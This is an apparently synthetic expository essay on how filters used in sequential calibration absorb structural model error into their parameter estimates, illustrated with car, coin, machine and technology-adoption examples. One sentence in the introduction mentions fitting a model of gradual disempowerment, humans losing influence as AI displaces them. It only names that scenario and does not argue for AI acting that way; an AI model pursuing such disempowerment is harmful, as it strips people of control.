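# Structural model error and parameter compensation in sequential calibration

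## Sequential calibration and the assumption that the model is correct

Calibration means adjusting a model's unknown parameters until its output fits the data, roughly as Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) describe it in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In sequential calibration, an algorithm called a filter updates the parameter estimates and their uncertainty with each new observation.

Engineers use filters to track moving objects and combine data from a robot's sensors, and epidemiologists use them to update their estimates of infection rates during an outbreak. The largest applications are in weather forecasting. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a forecasting problem has about a billion state variables and ten million observations, which must be combined within three to six hours. With so few observations per variable,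 the model's equations have to fill the gaps, so the result depends heavily on whether those equations are right.

A model's equations are never entirely right. A structural model error is a fault in the equations that no choice of parameter values can remove, such as a missing feedback. An ordinary filter does not represent this error separately, so the parameter estimates move away from their real-world values to make up for it, which is called parameter compensation. The reported uncertainty keeps shrinking even though the parameters no longer represent the quantities they were meant to. The same problem would arise in fitting a model of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

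### The state-space model

Filters work on a state-space model, which consists of two equations:

sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, θ) + ηₖ

yₖ = h(sₖ) + εₖ

The first equation describes how the state s, the list of quantities that vary over time, changes from step k − 1 to step k. The second links the state to the observation y. The parameters θ are fixed numbers that govern how the state changes.

For a car on a motorway, for example, the state is the car's position, the parameter is its speed, and f adds the distance driven in one hour to the previous position. The observation is a passenger's reading of the kilometre posts.

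The two remaining terms are noise. Process noise, η, is a random disturbance that the modeller adds to the state (or to a parameter) at each step; for the car it might represent traffic. Observation noise, ε, covers measurement errors. Carrassi and colleagues also include the mismatch between what an instrument measures and what the model represents, such as the difference between the temperature at one weather station and the average over a grid square. The modeller has to supply both variances, conventionally written Q for process noise and R for observation noise.

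Standard filters also assume that both noises average zero and are independent of each other and from one step to the next. If the noises are also Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the equations are linear, the Kalman filter gives the exact answer, and no other estimate has a smaller error variance.

### One cycle of prediction and update

Suppose that at noon the filter estimates that the car is at kilometre 180, with a variance of 12. The assumed speed is 90 km/h and the process noise has a variance of 4. The errors in the passenger's readings have a standard deviation of 3 km, so R is 9.

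The prediction step moves the estimate forward and widens the uncertainty. Writing m for the estimate, P for its variance and a minus sign for "before the new observation":

m⁻ₖ = mₖ₋₁ + 90 = 270

P⁻ₖ = Pₖ₋₁ + Q = 12 + 4 = 16

At one o'clock the passenger reads 260. The one-step error, which the filtering literature calls the innovation, is the new observation minus the filter's forecast of it:

eₖ = yₖ − m⁻ₖ = 260 − 270 = −10

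The update step then moves the estimate part of the way towards the observation. The fraction is the gain, K, and it depends on how uncertain the forecast is compared with the reading:

Kₖ = P⁻ₖ / (P⁻ₖ + R) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

mₖ = m⁻ₖ + Kₖeₖ = 270 − 6.4 = 263.6

Pₖ = (1 − Kₖ)P⁻ₖ = 0.36 × 16 = 5.76

The filter estimates that the car is at kilometre 263.6, with a standard deviation of 2.4 km, which is smaller than that of either the forecast (4 km) or the reading (3 km). The two o'clock estimate starts from these numbers.

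With several state variables, the same letters stand for vectors and matrices. If a matrix M advances the state by one step and a matrix H maps the state to the quantities the instruments measure, then P⁻ₖ = MPₖ₋₁Mᵀ + Q and Kₖ = P⁻ₖHᵀ(HP⁻ₖHᵀ + R)⁻¹.

Nonlinear equations require approximations. An ensemble Kalman filter runs many copies of the model in parallel, estimates the forecast mean and covariance from them, and shifts each copy using the gain. A particle filter instead gives more weight to the copies that match the observation and resamples the set according to those weights. Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* that particle filters perform poorly when the state has many dimensions because the weights degenerate; the ensemble method avoids this but loses some accuracy.

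### Estimating a parameter by adding it to the state

So far the speed has been assumed known. To estimate it, the modeller appends it to the state vector, which now holds position and speed, and uses the equation vₖ = vₖ₋₁ to keep it constant from one step to the next. Statisticians call this extended vector the augmented state. The filter then runs as before.

The kilometre posts show the car's position but not its speed, so the matrix H has a zero in the column for speed. The measurements update the speed estimate only through the correlation between speed and position, which exists because a faster car is also farther along. *Two-state filtering for joint state-parameter estimation* (2014) emphasises the importance of this covariance, which determines how much an error in the observed state changes the estimate of the unobserved parameter.

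The car example can be changed so that there is no process noise and the speed at noon is uncertain, with a mean of 90 km/h and a standard deviation of 2, independent of the position. The forecast for one o'clock is again kilometre 270 with a variance of 16, because uncertainty about speed now adds the variance of 4 that traffic added before. The reading of 260 again moves the position estimate to 263.6. It also lowers the speed estimate to 88.4 km/h and reduces its standard deviation from 2 to about 1.8.

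The method carries over to social models with little change. *Inference in epidemiological agent-based models using ensemble-based data assimilation* (2021) applies it to epidemic simulations that represent individual people, treating each unknown parameter as another unobserved variable. The parameters follow a random walk, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + noise, so that the estimates can track slow changes in their values. Golightly and colleagues note that such noise also helps because parameter values in a small ensemble tend to bunch too closely. They warn that results can be sensitive to how the noise is tuned, and that the augmented ensemble filter treats the relation between parameters and observations as linear and Gaussian, which may be unreasonable.

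Sequential calibration is a sound way to find an unknown constant in a correct model. Harlim (2015), in *Model error in data assimilation*, calls a wrong constant the simplest type of model error because its source is known, though the right value may still be hard to find. Finding that value removes the model error only if nothing else in the model is wrong.

### Three faults behind one shortfall

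The car was 10 km short of its forecast. There are at least three ways this could have come about.

The speed may be wrong. The driver said 90 km/h, but on this road the car does 80. The equation (new position equals old position plus speed times time) is still right, so correcting the speed is enough.

Or the reading may be wrong because the passenger mistook a 7 for a 6 in the rain. In that case, the car is at kilometre 270, as forecast, and the next reading will probably be close to the car's true position.

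The driver may also have stopped for coffee. At 90 km/h, a stop of six minutes and forty seconds reduces the distance travelled by exactly 10 km. In that case the speed and the reading are both right, and the discrepancy is a structural model error because the equation has no term for stops.

A single shortfall looks the same in all three cases. The forecast and the reading have a combined standard deviation of 5 km, so an error of 10 km is only two standard deviations and not especially alarming. In each case the filter lowers its speed estimate to 88.4 km/h. This is a step in the right direction if the car really does 80, and a small mistake if the passenger misread the post. If the driver stopped for coffee, it is parameter compensation, because the lower speed accounts for the stop even though the car was never driving at 88.4. If the driver made the same stop every hour, the estimate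 would keep falling towards 80, the wrong value that best fits the readings.

Whether that matters depends on how the 80 km/h figure is used. It works very well for predicting the arrival time as long as the stops continue. It would be a poor guide to whether the car had broken a speed limit of 85 km/h, or to the arrival time if the driver no longer stopped.

Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the prediction error of a calibrated model as a sum of structural, parametric and numerical parts, and keeps measurement error separate. The numerical part comes from solving the equations approximately on a computer, and it matters a good deal for weather models but very little for the car. He adds that the division is not unique, because the parts can be confounded and data may determine only certain combinations of them. A longer record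 helps separate measurement error from structural error, since measurement errors tend to cancel while a term missing from the model leaves a pattern. But a free parameter can absorb much of that pattern before anyone looks for it.

It can also be unclear what a parameter's true value is. Anyone can check a car's speed on the dashboard, so it makes sense to say that the estimate has drifted from the true value, but many parameters can't be checked this way. In a passage reproduced in UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, Kennedy and O'Hagan define model inadequacy as the difference between the real process, on average, and the model's output at the true values of its inputs. They then ask how to define those true values, since an inadequate model does not predict perfectly even there. The definition has to come from a meaning that the parameter has independently of the model.

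### What the reported uncertainty leaves out

The assumption on which everything else turns is easy to state. A filter computes the probability of the state and the parameters given the observations *and given the model*:

p(sₖ, θ | y₁, …, yₖ, M)

Here M stands for the two equations together with their noise distributions. The usual notation omits M, so it is easy to forget that the result depends on it. A standard deviation of 1.8 km/h on the speed describes how well the readings determine the speed of a car that moves without stopping. It does not account for the possibility that the car stops, unless the modeller has added an allowance for this.

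The update formulas make this concrete. The observation y appears in the formula for the estimate m, and it appears nowhere in the formulas for P⁻, K or P. Had the passenger read 269 or 150 at one o'clock, the filter would have reported the same standard deviation of 2.4 km for the position. In a linear Kalman filter with fixed noise variances, then, the reported uncertainty depends on how many observations there are and how precise the modeller takes them to be. How badly the forecasts miss has no effect on it. (In nonlinear filters the data do have some influence, because the estimates determine where the filter evaluates the equations, but this is no check on whether the equations are right.)

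*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) illustrates the point with a single constant observed repeatedly with noise. Given enough data, the Bayesian answer converges on one value of the constant, whether or not the data really come from a constant plus noise. The paper proposes a different update rule, under which uncertainty disappears only if the model is right. The need to depart from Bayes's rule to get this behaviour suggests that the rule itself assumes the model is correct. It weighs only the possibilities the modeller has listed, so a structure that is not on the list gets no weight, whatever the data.

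Filters usually allow for model error by adding process noise, and the amount is a matter of judgement. Smyl notes that too little makes the filter overconfident, while too much makes it underuse the model's dynamics. Process noise in the standard filter also averages zero, whereas some model errors always act in one direction, as a coffee stop only ever makes the car late. *Model error and sequential data assimilation. A deterministic formulation* (Carrassi, Vannitsem and Nicolis, 2018) shows that, for small errors, an unbiased estimate stays unbiased when a perfect model carries it forward but can become biased when the model is faulty. Extra variance widens the margin around a biased estimate but does not correct the bias.

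Overconfidence is also hard to correct, because a small P⁻ produces a small gain, and later observations then hardly change the estimate. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes this effect for filters that underestimate their uncertainty because they approximate nonlinear equations. The cause there is different, but an underestimated P⁻ reduces the gain in the same way whatever the cause.

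### A toy system with one missing feedback

The car example helps build intuition but is too simple for much else. In a slightly richer case, the truth is fully known and the model is wrong in exactly one respect.

Let x be a share, say the share of firms that use some new technology. It starts at x₀ = 0.05, and its true growth rate is 0.30(1 − x) a year:

ln xₖ₊₁ = ln xₖ + 0.30(1 − xₖ)

Growth is fast while few firms have the technology and slows as the supply of firms without it runs out. The factor (1 − x) is a balancing feedback, a loop that counteracts the change that drives it. Once a year an observer measures the growth of the past year in logarithms, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02:

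yₖ = ln xₖ − ln xₖ₋₁ + εₖ

The modeller does not know about the feedback and fits a model with one constant growth rate, g:

gₖ = gₖ₋₁

yₖ = gₖ + εₖ

The observations measure growth directly, so the filter needs only g as a state variable. It starts from a wide range of possible values for g and has no process noise, as is common for a parameter that the modeller assumes is constant. The modeller also uses the correct value for the observation noise. The only error is the missing factor (1 − x), and no single value of g can compensate for it over the whole course of growth.

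The fault is hard to see at first because true growth falls only from 0.285 in the first year to 0.280 in the second, a decline about a quarter the size of the noise in a single observation.

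## Where a parameter settles when the model is wrong

The filter in the toy system is limited to constant growth rates, all of which are wrong. A coin example shows what Bayes's rule does in this situation. Suppose the coin lands heads half the time, but the modeller allows only two possibilities, 40% heads or 70% heads, and gives them equal odds at the start. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of 40%. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, they are about 630,000 to 1, so the modeller is practically certain of a value that is off by ten percentage points.

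The arithmetic is correct. Of the two values on the list, 40% predicts these tosses slightly better. Each toss multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.07 on average, and these factors compound as long as the tosses continue. If 50% had been on the list, the same tosses would have moved the odds towards it.

### Distance from the truth

To work out in advance which wrong value will win, one needs a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the real process. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy:

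KL(θ) = E₀[log p₀(y) − log p(y | θ)]

Here p₀ is the true distribution of the data, p(y | θ) is the model's distribution at parameter value θ, and E₀ is an average over data from the real process. The divergence is the average log probability that a forecaster loses by using the model instead of the true distribution. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

For the coin, the divergence is 0.020 at 40% heads and 0.087 at 70%. The difference of 0.067 is the average gain in log odds per toss. Over 100 tosses it comes to 6.7, which is the natural logarithm of about 800.

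Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the divergence between two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and different means. It equals the squared difference between the means, divided by 2σ². So when the noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, the parameter value that minimizes the divergence is the least-squares fit.

The value of θ with the smallest divergence is the best-fitting wrong value, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value, θ*. The lecture notes also explain why maximum likelihood finds it. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches E₀[log p(y | θ)], which equals a constant minus KL(θ). The constant depends only on the truth, so the θ that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the divergence.

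The standard rigorous treatment is White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. The estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, but White cautions that this limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted to know.

The Bayesian posterior of a wrong model also concentrates at θ*, as Berk had shown by 1970. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, with enough data, this posterior is approximately normal, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a width proportional to 1/√n. The theorem requires a reasonably smooth model, a prior that does not rule out the neighbourhood of θ*, and a single best value. If the listed values for the coin were 40% and 60%, they would tie, and the posterior odds between them would swing back and forth without settling.

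### Observations that arrive in sequence

Unlike coin tosses, the observations in a filter are usually not independent, because today's state depends on yesterday's. Douc and Moulines (2012) extended the result to this case in *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimation in misspecified hidden Markov models*. "Hidden Markov model" is another name for a state-space model, and the class includes the linear Gaussian models that the Kalman filter handles exactly.

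Their starting point is that the log-likelihood of a whole record is a sum of one-step forecasts:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) = Σ log p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, θ)

Each term is the log probability that the model assigned to an observation after processing all earlier ones. Douc and Moulines prove that the average of these terms converges to a function of θ, and that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the set of values that maximize this function. These values also minimize the divergence per time step. When a time-series model is wrong, maximum likelihood therefore selects the parameter values that give the best one-step forecasts on average, with no added weight for good forecasts twenty steps ahead.

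The theorem concerns maximum likelihood, so it does not directly cover a filter's posterior, let alone an ensemble filter's approximation of it. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) comes closer by proving a version of the Kleijn and van der Vaart result that allows for dependent data, but it assumes that the posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true value.

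Douc and Moulines assume a stationary and ergodic record, which is a more serious limitation here. The statistical behaviour of the observations must not change over time, and one long record must be enough to reveal the averages. Daily temperature anomalies in a stable climate might roughly meet these conditions, but an epidemic or a spreading technology does not, because it passes through each stage only once. The best-fitting value may then keep changing, as in the toy system.

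### Two variances and one bias

The reported uncertainty has its own problem, which is separate from the question of where the estimate ends up. Two variances are involved:

variance that the posterior reports: V⁻¹/n

variance of the estimate over repeated samples: V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n

V is the curvature of the divergence at θ*, or how steeply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away. D is the variance across observations of the slope of the log-likelihood at θ*. If the model is right, D equals V and the second formula reduces to the first, but D and V generally differ if the model is wrong. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

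Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the difference with a modeller who estimates a mean and assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 3, the 95% intervals contain the true mean only about 49% of the time. If it is really 0.5, they contain it almost always. A wrong model can therefore produce intervals that are too wide or too narrow.

In that example the sandwich formula is a complete repair. The modeller is wrong about the noise but right about the mean, so θ* is the true value and only the width of the interval needs fixing. A structural model error usually moves θ* itself. The total error then has two parts:

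estimate − true value = (estimate − θ*) + (θ* − true value)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows and whose size is given by the sandwich formula. The second part is bias, the amount of parameter compensation in the limit. It does not depend on n, and neither variance formula includes it. Correcting the variance therefore fixes the margin of error for sampling but leaves the bias unchanged.

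Statisticians disagree about how useful that is. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009) argues that the usual standard errors are nearly correct when the model is nearly correct, and that the parameters of a seriously wrong model are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) defends the sandwich estimator by reinterpreting a regression slope as the slope of the best linear approximation to the true relationship, whatever its form. The sandwich estimator gives correct standard errors for that slope in large samples.

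The two views share the same mathematics but differ on whether the best approximation is worth knowing. It often is for someone summarising a data set. But a modeller who wants to know how fast a disease spreads, or how strongly one part of a society drives another, is trying to estimate a particular quantity, and for that purpose the first view seems more relevant.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

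Anthony O'Hagan, the statistician who co-wrote the calibration paper with Kennedy, uses a very small example to make the bias visible. In O'Hagan (2014), *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a simple machine turns effort x into work. In an ideal machine the work would be βx, where β is the rate at which effort converts into work. The true β is 0.65, but friction and other losses grow with effort, so the real output is

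0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The modeller leaves out the losses and fits the straight line βx. β still has a true value, 0.65, which is the slope of the real curve at the origin, where the losses vanish.

O'Hagan fitted the line to samples of different sizes, with inputs spread evenly over three ranges. The numbers in brackets are posterior standard deviations.

| Observations | Inputs 0.1 to 2 | Inputs 0.1 to 4 | Inputs 2 to 6 |
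|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate barely moves while its standard deviation falls by more than half. The true value of 0.65 is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. In the first column, the estimate with 31 observations was by chance almost exactly right, at 0.656, and the additional data then moved it towards 0.605.

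The bottom row gives three different limits for one machine because the slope of the line that fits exactly changes with the input. At input x, that slope is 0.65/(1 + 0.05x), which is 0.647 at x = 0.1, 0.591 at x = 2 and 0.500 at x = 6. Least squares averages these slopes with weights proportional to x², so the estimate depends on which inputs are in the sample as well as on the machine. The limit of 0.529 is for this machine with inputs from 2 to 6.

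*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model as misspecified if its best-fitting parameters change when the distribution of the inputs changes. If the model is right, that distribution affects only the precision of the estimates.

Someone who has only one range of data sees none of this. O'Hagan remarks that even with the simple machine it takes a lot of data to notice any curvature, and that in complex models it is just harder to see what is going wrong. The fuller paper behind the example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), describes the resulting estimates and predictions as biased and over-confident. (All of these results are for the line on its own, without a discrepancy term for the gap between line and curve.)

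A second example from O'Hagan uses time as the input, which makes it closer to a filtering problem. An object in a hot medium heats up, then cools as the medium cools. The model for its temperature is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ governs the cooling. The real curve has a slightly different shape, with a true initial heating rate of 10 and a peak at time 2.24.

With 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1, O'Hagan estimates a heating rate of 10.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the fitted model puts the peak at time 5.0, more than twice as late as the real one. When the 91 observations run from time 0.4 to 4 instead, the predicted peak moves to 2.52 and the estimated cooling parameter moves to 0.401, close to its true value of 0.413. But the estimated heating rate moves further from its true value, to 12.77 with a standard deviation of 0.19, which is an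 error of nearly 15 standard deviations.

### The toy system after three, five and ten years

The toy system from the previous section has the same kind of fault. The true growth rate is 0.30(1 − x) a year, but the modeller fits a constant g.

To solve it by hand, it helps to let the balancing feedback act continuously through the year instead of once a year. The share then follows the logistic curve, which has a simple formula:

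x(t) = 1 / (1 + 19e^(−0.3t))

The share starts at 0.05 as before, and reaches 0.115 after three years, 0.191 after five and 0.514 after ten.

The filter's estimate of g after n years is simply the average of the n growth measurements. Each has a noise of 0.02, so the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.02/√n. The yearly growth figures add up to ln x(n) − ln x(0), so the expected estimate is

ĝ = ln(x(n) / 0.05) / n

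For ten years this is ln(0.514/0.05)/10 = 0.233. The table compares the estimate with 0.30, the initial growth rate, before the balancing feedback begins to act.

| Years of data | Estimate of g | Reported standard deviation | Distance from 0.30, in standard deviations | Actual growth in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.012 | 2.0 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 0.268 | 0.009 | 3.6 | 0.249 |
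| 10 | 0.233 | 0.006 | 10.6 | 0.157 |

(Applying the feedback once a year, as in the original equation, gives 0.280, 0.272 and 0.238 instead, and the rest of the story is the same.)

After three years the estimate is a little low, but the true value is still within about two standard deviations. After ten years the odds under the filter are more than 10²⁴ to 1 in favor of 0.233 over 0.30. The estimate is also far above the latest year's growth. It describes the average over the decade, not the start of the process or its present state.

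The forecast is much worse than the estimate. If the modeller takes the share in year 10 as known and lets it grow at 0.233 a year for another ten years, the result for year 20 is

0.514 × e^(2.33) = 5.3

The true share in year 20 is 0.955. A share of 5.3 would mean that 530% of firms use the technology. The reported uncertainty does not indicate an error this large, since the 95% range implied by the standard deviation of g runs from about 4.7 to 6.0, and a share cannot exceed 1.

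The sandwich variance estimator does not correct the forecast. Its simplest version replaces the assumed noise variance with the actual scatter of the observations around 0.233, which includes the steady decline in growth. The standard deviation of g rises from 0.006 to about 0.014, which is more realistic, but the 95% range for year 20 becomes 4.0 to 7.0, which is still impossible for a share. Widening the range around a constant growth rate does not restore the missing factor (1 − x), which keeps the share below 1.

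Nor has the estimate settled. Ten more years of data would bring it down to 0.147, more than 13 of the year-10 standard deviations below 0.233. Since growth eventually stops, the average keeps falling towards zero for as long as anyone keeps recording. This is the case that the stationarity assumption of Douc and Moulines excludes: at every date there is a best-fitting value for the data so far, and the filter reports it with growing confidence, but there is no fixed value for it to converge on. (A filter with process noise on g would follow the decline more closely, at the price of a parameter that drifts.)

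### Physical and tuning parameters

O'Hagan distinguishes two kinds of parameter. A physical parameter stands for something real, such as the efficiency of the machine, and its true value is of interest in its own right. A tuning parameter is included to make the model fit better, and its "true" value, if it has one, is of no interest.

For a tuning parameter, compensation can be harmless, or even the purpose of tuning. The line 0.565x predicts the machine's output to within 0.1 for all inputs between 0.1 and 4, a range over which the output rises to about 2.2. If that is accurate enough for the job, it does not matter that 0.565 is not the machine's real efficiency.

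The same line predicts an output of 11.3 at an input of 20, where the machine delivers 6.5. O'Hagan's summary of the general case is that a model with no allowance for its own error gives wrong predictions both inside and outside the observed range, and more data reduces the calculated uncertainty of both. Inside the range, though, the data limit how wrong the predictions can be.

The distinction depends partly on how a number is used, so the same number can change from one kind to the other without being recalculated. In the toy system, 0.233 is a good measure of how fast the share grew on average over ten years. If a colleague then uses it as "the growth rate" for a country where 5% of firms have just adopted the technology, it becomes a physical parameter, and it is too low. It predicts a share of 0.101 after three years, when the true share is 0.115.

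Some physical parameters have a clearer true value than others. O'Hagan defines the machine's efficiency and the object's heating rate as slopes at the origin, which anyone could measure without the model. The cooling parameter, θ₂, has no exactly right value because the real object does not cool exponentially. He takes his value of 0.413 from the slope of the real temperature curve, on a logarithmic scale, at its point of inflection. That convention is reasonable, but choosing another point could have given a different "true" value. The true values of most parameters in social models also depend on a choice of this kind.

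Even inside the observed range, a compensated parameter fails if the system changes. Suppose an engineer removes the friction from the simple machine. At an input of 4, well inside the range of the data, the real output rises from 2.17 to 2.60. The fitted line still gives 2.26, because the modeller folded the friction into β and the model has no separate friction term to remove.

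## How a filter passes model error into its parameters

The best-fitting wrong value is where the estimates of a wrong model end up, and a filter moves towards it one observation at a time. For a parameter θ that the modeller has appended to the state, each move is

θ_new = θ_old + C(C_y + R)⁻¹e

Here e is the one-step error, C is the covariance between the parameter and the predicted observation, C_y is the variance of the predicted observation, and R is the noise variance. An ensemble filter estimates C and C_y from its copies of the model, each run with its own value of θ.

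In the car example, a car going 1 km/h faster travels 1 km farther in an hour, so C equals the variance of the speed, 4. With C_y = 16, R = 9 and e = −10, the speed estimate changes by 4/(16 + 9) × (−10) = −1.6, from 90 to 88.4 km/h.

### Every correlated parameter moves

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2012) point out in *A study of enhancive parameter correction with coupled data assimilation* that observations affect a parameter only through the covariance C. The formula has no term for the cause of the error. If e is negative, the filter lowers every parameter with a positive C and raises every one with a negative C.

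Suppose the modeller also allows for a fixed offset in the passenger's readings, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 km. The variance of the predicted reading rises to 18.25, and the offset's covariance with it is 2.25. After the same shortfall of 10 km, the filter lowers its estimate of the speed by 1.5 km/h and its estimate of the offset by 1.2 km. If the driver had stopped for coffee, neither the speed nor the offset caused the shortfall, but the filter still changes both estimates in proportion to their covariances with the predicted reading.

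One such push does little harm, and pushes from random errors mostly cancel. But a term missing from the equations can produce errors of the same sign step after step, and the resulting pushes add up. Su, Yang and colleagues (2010) explain in *Parameter estimation in ensemble based snow data assimilation* that a biased one-step error makes the mean of the parameter ensemble drift, and that the correlation between parameter and observation helps to set the direction and size of the drift. In the car example, the filter would eventually correct most of a repeated shortfall by changing the speed, since a fixed offset cannot explain a gap that grows by 10 km every hour.

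Because the covariance is an estimate, a chance correlation in a small ensemble can make the filter adjust a parameter that has no effect on the observation. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating only the state at first and adding the parameters once the state estimate has settled. In their simplified climate model, one parameter then converged within 5 time units, whereas it had not converged after 400 time units when they estimated it from the start.

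### Lock-in and tracking

How far the pushes carry a parameter depends on whether the gain shrinks. In the toy system, the observations measure the growth rate g directly and g has no process noise, so each observation adds the same amount of precision:

1/Pₜ = 1/Pₜ₋₁ + 1/R

Starting from a very wide prior, this gives Pₜ = R/t and a gain of 1/t. The tenth observation moves the estimate by a tenth of its one-step error, and the hundredth by a hundredth. Parameters that affect the observations less directly follow roughly the same pattern. A wrong value therefore becomes harder to correct, because each new observation moves it by a smaller fraction of the error, however large the errors become.

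The usual way to prevent lock-in is to let the parameter follow a random walk. The random walk adds variance at each step, the observation removes some, and the gain settles where the two balance. For a steady gain of 0.5 in the toy system, the variance before each update must equal R, which is 0.0004. The update halves it to 0.0002, so the random walk must add 0.0002 a year, a standard deviation of 0.0141. The estimate is then a weighted average of past growth in which the latest year has a weight of one half, the year before one quarter, and so on.

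The table compares the two filters, using expected values and a gain of 0.5 from the second year onwards.

| Year | Actual growth in that year | Estimate without parameter noise | Estimate with random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.268 | 0.259 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.147 | 0.022 |

The random-walk estimate follows the decline with a lag of about one year. It falls from 0.28 to 0.02 because the model omits the factor (1 − x), and only this parameter can adjust to compensate. The estimate therefore reflects the model's error rather than a fixed property of the system.

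The long forecast improves much less. From a share of 0.514 in year 10, growth at 0.177 a year gives

0.514 × e^(1.77) = 3.0

for year 20, where the true share is 0.955. The model without parameter noise gave 5.3. If the modeller also carries the random walk forward through the ten forecast years, the 95% range runs from 1.6 to 5.6, so even the bottom of the range is impossible for a share. The range is wide because the random walk may take growth up or down, with equal probability. The real feedback only ever takes it down.

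### Covariance inflation

In an ensemble filter, the same problem appears as a loss of spread. *An efficient and robust estimation of spatio-temporally distributed parameters in dynamic models* (2023) states that an update always reduces a parameter's variance, and calls maintaining the right variance the primary challenge in estimating time-varying parameters. If the copies have nearly the same parameter value, C is close to zero and updates stop changing the parameter.

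Covariance inflation restores the spread artificially. Multiplicative inflation multiplies each copy's distance from the ensemble mean by a factor slightly above 1, and additive inflation adds a different random perturbation to each copy. Harlim describes a third method, relaxation to the prior, which moves the updated variance part of the way back towards its value before the update.

For parameters, Su and colleagues use conditional covariance inflation, which adds noise only when the variance falls below a floor, and only enough to reach it. In the toy system, a floor of 0.02 on the standard deviation of g would produce the same gain of 0.5 as the random walk above. Zhang and colleagues set the floor according to how sensitive the model is to each parameter, so that parameters with weak effects keep more spread.

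*Accounting for model error due to unresolved scales within ensemble Kalman filtering* (2014) explains that modellers originally introduced inflation because small ensembles underestimate their own variance, but that tuning it also lets them partly compensate for other errors, including model error. A well-tuned inflation factor may therefore partly reflect errors in the model's equations, and anyone who later corrects those equations would have to tune it again.

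### Whether the state or the parameter absorbs the error

The noise settings also determine how the filter divides the error between position and speed. In the car example without process noise, the one o'clock forecast had a variance of 16, of which 12 came from the position at noon and 4 from the speed. Suppose the modeller trusts the speed more and gives it a variance of 1, but adds process noise of 3 for traffic. The forecast variance is still 16, and the gain for the position is still 0.64. With the same reading, the position estimate is again kilometre 263.6, but the speed falls by 0.4 km/h instead of 1.6 because the modeller attributed less of the forecast variance to the speed.

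Giving the parameter no variance does not solve the problem either. If the modeller fixes the speed at 90 km/h and keeps a process noise of 4, and the driver stops for coffee every hour, the filter corrects the position at each update, but the same error returns in the next forecast. The forecasts settle about 21 km ahead of the car.

Appending the noise levels to the state does not let the filter estimate them. *Inference of stochastic parameterizations for model error treatment* (2018) traces the difficulty to a lack of correlation between such parameters and the ensemble mean. More traffic noise makes the forecast less certain without moving it forwards or backwards, so C is about zero and the update barely changes the estimated noise level. Methods that do estimate noise levels run a second filter around the first, or use the size of past errors.

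### Pairs of wrong values that cancel

A filter that estimates several parameters has more ways to fit the data with wrong values. Suppose the share of firms using a technology grows at an adoption rate a minus an abandonment rate d, with true values of 0.35 and 0.05. The data measure only a − d, which is 0.30 while few firms have the technology. If the modeller starts with a = 0.50 and d = 0.10 and is equally unsure of both, each update lowers a and raises d by the same amount. The estimates converge on 0.45 and 0.15, which have the correct difference but are each too high by 0.10.

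*Unraveling uncertainties in hydrologic model calibration* (Clark and Vrugt, 2006) addresses a problem that hydrologists call compensatory parameters. It can occur even if the equations are right. In this simple case, the variances of a and d never fall below half their starting values, which is a warning sign. Using the estimate of a or d alone can lead to wrong predictions. For example, halving abandonment would raise growth from 0.30 to 0.325, but the calibrated model predicts 0.375.

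The snow model of Su and colleagues has such a pair of parameters. Raising the first, which governs how much ground a given depth of snow covers, reduces the amount of snow. Raising the second, the share of liquid water that the snow can hold, increases it. The only observation is the amount of snow, expressed as its water equivalent. When the filter estimated both parameters using the correct equations, it recovered the first but left the second near 0.06, when the true value was 0.01.

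A model can also get a total nearly right while simulating an underlying process wrongly. Su and colleagues ran the filter with the water-holding parameter fixed at 0.08, eight times its true value, and estimated only the snow-cover parameter. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the snow amounts scored 0.96, compared with 0.98 when both parameters had their true values. But the simulated snow cooled too little at night, because too much water refroze in it and gave off heat.

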